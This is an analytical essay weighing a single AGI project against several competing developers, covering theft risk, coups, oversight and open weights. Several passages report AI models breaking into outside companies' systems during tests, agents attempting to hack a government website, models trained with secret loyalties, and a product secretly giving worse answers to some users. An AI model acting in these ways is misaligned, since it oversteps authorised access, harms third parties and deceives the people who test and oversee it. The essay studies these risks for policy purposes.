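A developer with a large lead can spend time on safety without falling behind, and merging developers might create such a lead. The most detailed comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a non-profit that studies the effects of advanced AI. If the United States pooled its companies' chips, it might get far enough ahead of China to slow down later, when safety work would matter most.

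The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives a rough estimate of the gain. If better methods cut costs tenfold a year, a project with three times the budget of any one company would gain nearly six months. The gain would disappear if China tripled the budget of its own leading project in response. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced.

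With fewer developers, there are also fewer places to steal model weights from. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 41 per cent. Securing even one developer takes a lot of work. Anthropic has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

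In the five-developer example, a single project would be safer only if its annual risk stayed below 41 per cent. Forethought expects such a project to have better defences but also to attract more determined attacks, and can't tell which effect would be larger. It thinks a merger would do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and a strong motive to keep trying. The government could get some of the benefit without a merger by providing or requiring strong security at several companies.

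### One national project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI before China does. Forethought warns that slowing down at the crucial moment might be politically harder for a project with this purpose, even if it had a longer lead.

The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to who would be in charge if a government took over AI development today. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out that the US government started and oversaw that project and understood the science. With AI, the government would depend on the companies' staff to tell it what their systems could do.

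Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to nationalise the AI companies for a different reason. He sees them as a dangerous enterprise that is embedding itself in the security state, and wants to take it from its owners. But nationalisation would give the executive branch the same systems, transferring the power without dividing it.

### One international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

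This temporary monopoly would let the project slow down, perhaps for a few months, while AI was improving very quickly. The project could also hold back the most dangerous uses. The proposal favors a group of democracies over a single country because each member would fear losing power to the others and so would insist on checks.

Equity would determine votes:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
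| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Countries and companies that join later | 23% |

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, so it could make ordinary decisions alone, since these need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and the other eight founders would together have just enough, at 67 per cent. But shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 78, or exactly two-thirds, and could make major decisions alone. The proposal's summary prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

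Leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that could disable the project's data centres. This is a strong check on any one country, but it brings back the unilateralist's curse. If each founder had a 5 per cent chance a year of using the switch by mistake, there would be a 37 per cent chance each year that at least one of them did. In a milder version, each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

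Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that no single country could use them. This protects the weights better in storage than in use, since someone has to combine the parts to run the model.

The author still tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up less dramatically than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

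### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of all three. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into models that the army and government later adopt. Or a small group could keep to itself a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

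Forethought thinks a single project would make secret loyalties and exclusive access more likely. Rivals have the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty, and competition pushes companies to sell access to their best models instead of keeping them to themselves. A single project would also work more closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. This would take a much larger jump in capability than any so far. In the summer of 2026, several developers were within six months of the leader.

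The beliefs of one company's staff also matter more when there are fewer companies. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority over to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If one of several developers decided to hand over authority, the others could refuse to follow, but if there were only one project, the public would have no alternative.

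Companies could also gain a lot of power without a coup. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Since the middle of 2026, six large companies have released personal agents that they want people to use for shopping, news, messages and public services. A company that controlled most people's agents could influence their political beliefs or threaten to cut off essential services. Users who can easily switch to another agent are harder to coerce.

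### Single points of failure

In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned the UK's AI Safety Summit that reliance on a handful of companies was creating single points of failure, parts whose breakdown stops or endangers everything that depends on them. Financial regulators had already raised this risk. Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies.

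The incidents of 2026 support this warning. The three break-ins by Anthropic's models followed a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. According to KTVU, Meta's model also broke into another company after a configuration error in Irregular's tests gave it internet access. The two developers share responsibility for those tests, but mistakes involving one small contractor contributed to break-ins by both companies' models.

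A government's mistake can also affect more people when there are fewer developers. When the US government's order in June led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for 18 days, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the only developer, they would have had no comparable model.

A single regulator has the same weakness. If it overlooks some kind of flaw, or the industry has captured it, it may approve models with the same flaw from every developer. Two evaluators that each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models would together miss only 4 per cent, if their mistakes are independent and either can block a release.

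### What outside researchers contribute

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he argues that "safety is error correction", and that medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He thinks more of the best researchers should be studying frontier models, but universities can hardly get access to them.

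His example is an Anthropic policy under which a product could secretly give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models. Researchers objected, and Anthropic changed the policy. This suggests that outsiders can still influence a leading developer, but only if they know what it is doing. A secretly weakened model could also mislead anyone testing it for faults.

There is good evidence that outsiders find problems. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Later that month, Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website with methods like those OpenAI's agents had used.

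Aviation gives mixed support to Konwinski's argument. Crash investigators publish their findings, which helps every airline, but two companies make most large airliners and neither publishes its full designs. Outsiders can correct many errors in a concentrated industry if the law gives them access to the evidence.

### The case for open weights

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and investor Ramez Naam (2026) goes further and favours the widest possible access. He regards concentrated power as the greatest risk. He argues that wide access helps people defend their own computer systems, and that developers could use each other's models as checks. He thinks several competing closed developers are much safer than one, and that open-weight models further reduce the danger of monopoly.

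Open weights make a model easier to check. A researcher can examine it without the developer's permission, and the developer can't secretly change or withdraw the researcher's copy. This would be particularly useful for finding secret loyalties.

The argument about defence is weaker, because attackers can use the same models before a fix reaches every user, as in the Firefox experiment. Naam accepts that open models will cause some damage, as every technology has, but thinks the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism.

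A developer could wait some months before publishing a model's weights, which would give defenders time to prepare and still give researchers a copy nobody could take back. For dangers that nobody can fix in a few months, such as help with making a biological weapon, it would be safer not to publish weights with that ability at all.

### Accident or domination?

The two sides disagree mostly about which danger is greater. Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate. But Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. It accepts that a greater danger of AI takeover could outweigh its concern about power. Naam would change his mind if he believed a model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction.

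An invented example shows why these estimates matter. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and each of its rivals independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. With *n* developers, the chance that a given developer tries and succeeds is 0.05 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹. Each developer also has some chance of causing a catastrophic accident.

| Developers | Chance of a seizure of power | Chance of either disaster, if each has a 2% accident risk | Chance of either disaster, if each has a 0.5% accident risk |
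|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.9% | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18.4% | 5.0% |

A single developer is safest if each developer has a 2 per cent accident risk, but about six is safest if that risk is 0.5 per cent. Accounting for the possible misuse of published weights would lower the safest number, because each extra developer might publish its weights.

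Having more developers reduces the risk that one of them seizes power only if they can stop one another. If each developer had a 5 per cent chance of seizing power when unopposed, and each rival had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping it, the overall risk would rise from 5 per cent with one developer to about 12 per cent with three, because more developers could try. Six companies that all depended on the same government might therefore be a weaker check than three independent ones.

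### Would a leader use its margin for safety?

There is some evidence that a leading developer would give up part of its lead for safety. Anthropic held back its Mythos models for about four months and later postponed training while it was ahead in the public rankings. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So far, however, leading developers have given up only weeks or months of their leads for safety.

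Commercial pressure limits how long a leading developer will wait. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many of the companies' views on safety are genuine. But he says the companies "don't have huge moats", or lasting advantages that would protect them from cheaper rivals.

A monopoly would remove much of this pressure to hurry. It would also remove the pressure behind Amodei's "race to the top", since recruits and customers who disliked the project's safety practices would have no other leading developer to choose. Forethought adds that competitors have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A single project would be more careful only if its managers wanted to be, or if someone else could make them.

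### Can anyone check a few strong developers?

Governments can stop a private company, as the June order showed, but checks that depend on a company's consent are weaker. In 2023 Kak said the companies' promises on testing would be "fragile" until lawmakers made them binding. Three years later, the White House Accord was still voluntary, and OpenAI had given its outside assessors less access than Altman had promised.

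One advantage of public control is that voters can remove a government but not a company's owners. But Sharma and Monalisa warn in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that governments increasingly exercise authority through systems that private companies build. A government might hesitate to punish a company whose software its army or tax office relies on.

Executive control is also dangerous because nobody independent would be checking the leading project if a government both ran and supervised it. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Il Giornale's *Trump, mossa strategica*, an Italian opinion piece, compares the force to the Manhattan Project because it concentrates decisions in the executive and, at least for now, leaves Congress out. The force has not taken over any developer.

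Forethought has not seen a plan that would reliably stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it was very powerful. A project's leaders can reverse its internal rules, but having several developers is harder to undo because each has its own owners, staff and computers. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several institutions access to powerful AI, so that the executive doesn't have much better systems than the legislature or courts.

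### Few developers under public oversight

One compromise would leave a few developers in place and give public authorities more power over them, as Amodei's five principles would. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks for limits on the regulator's power and funding for independent evaluators. Developers would have to protect their systems against their own staff as well as outsiders, which would make it harder for an employee to plant a secret loyalty in one.

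This arrangement leaves several companies able to expose one another and keeps the number of sites to inspect small. But it could also make the leaders' position permanent. Critics worry that a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen them just as others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The rules would therefore need to let a new company reach the frontier if it met the same safety standards.

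### Concentrated training, wide access

Another design would concentrate only the most dangerous stage of development. In one version from Forethought, a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would limit racing at the frontier while giving the public a choice of suppliers. But the project would still have the most powerful model before anyone else, and someone would have to make sure the project didn't use it.

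Under a looser version, several developers would continue to train models but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. Rival teams could then expose a dangerous project, but a mistake by the approving body would still affect them all.

Forethought also suggests requiring a leading developer to sell others the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Effective compute measures both the number of operations used in training and improvements in methods. If operations grow fourfold a year and methods improve tenfold, effective compute grows fortyfold, so a model with a tenth as much is about seven and a half months behind the best. The rule would prevent a very long lead, but each buyer would give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

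Konwinski proposes a research commons, which would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He doesn't expect its budget to match those of the largest companies. By the earlier formula, a commons with a hundredth of the leader's budget could build only what the leader had built two years before. Its researchers would need the right to test the leaders' models in order to find faults in the newest systems.
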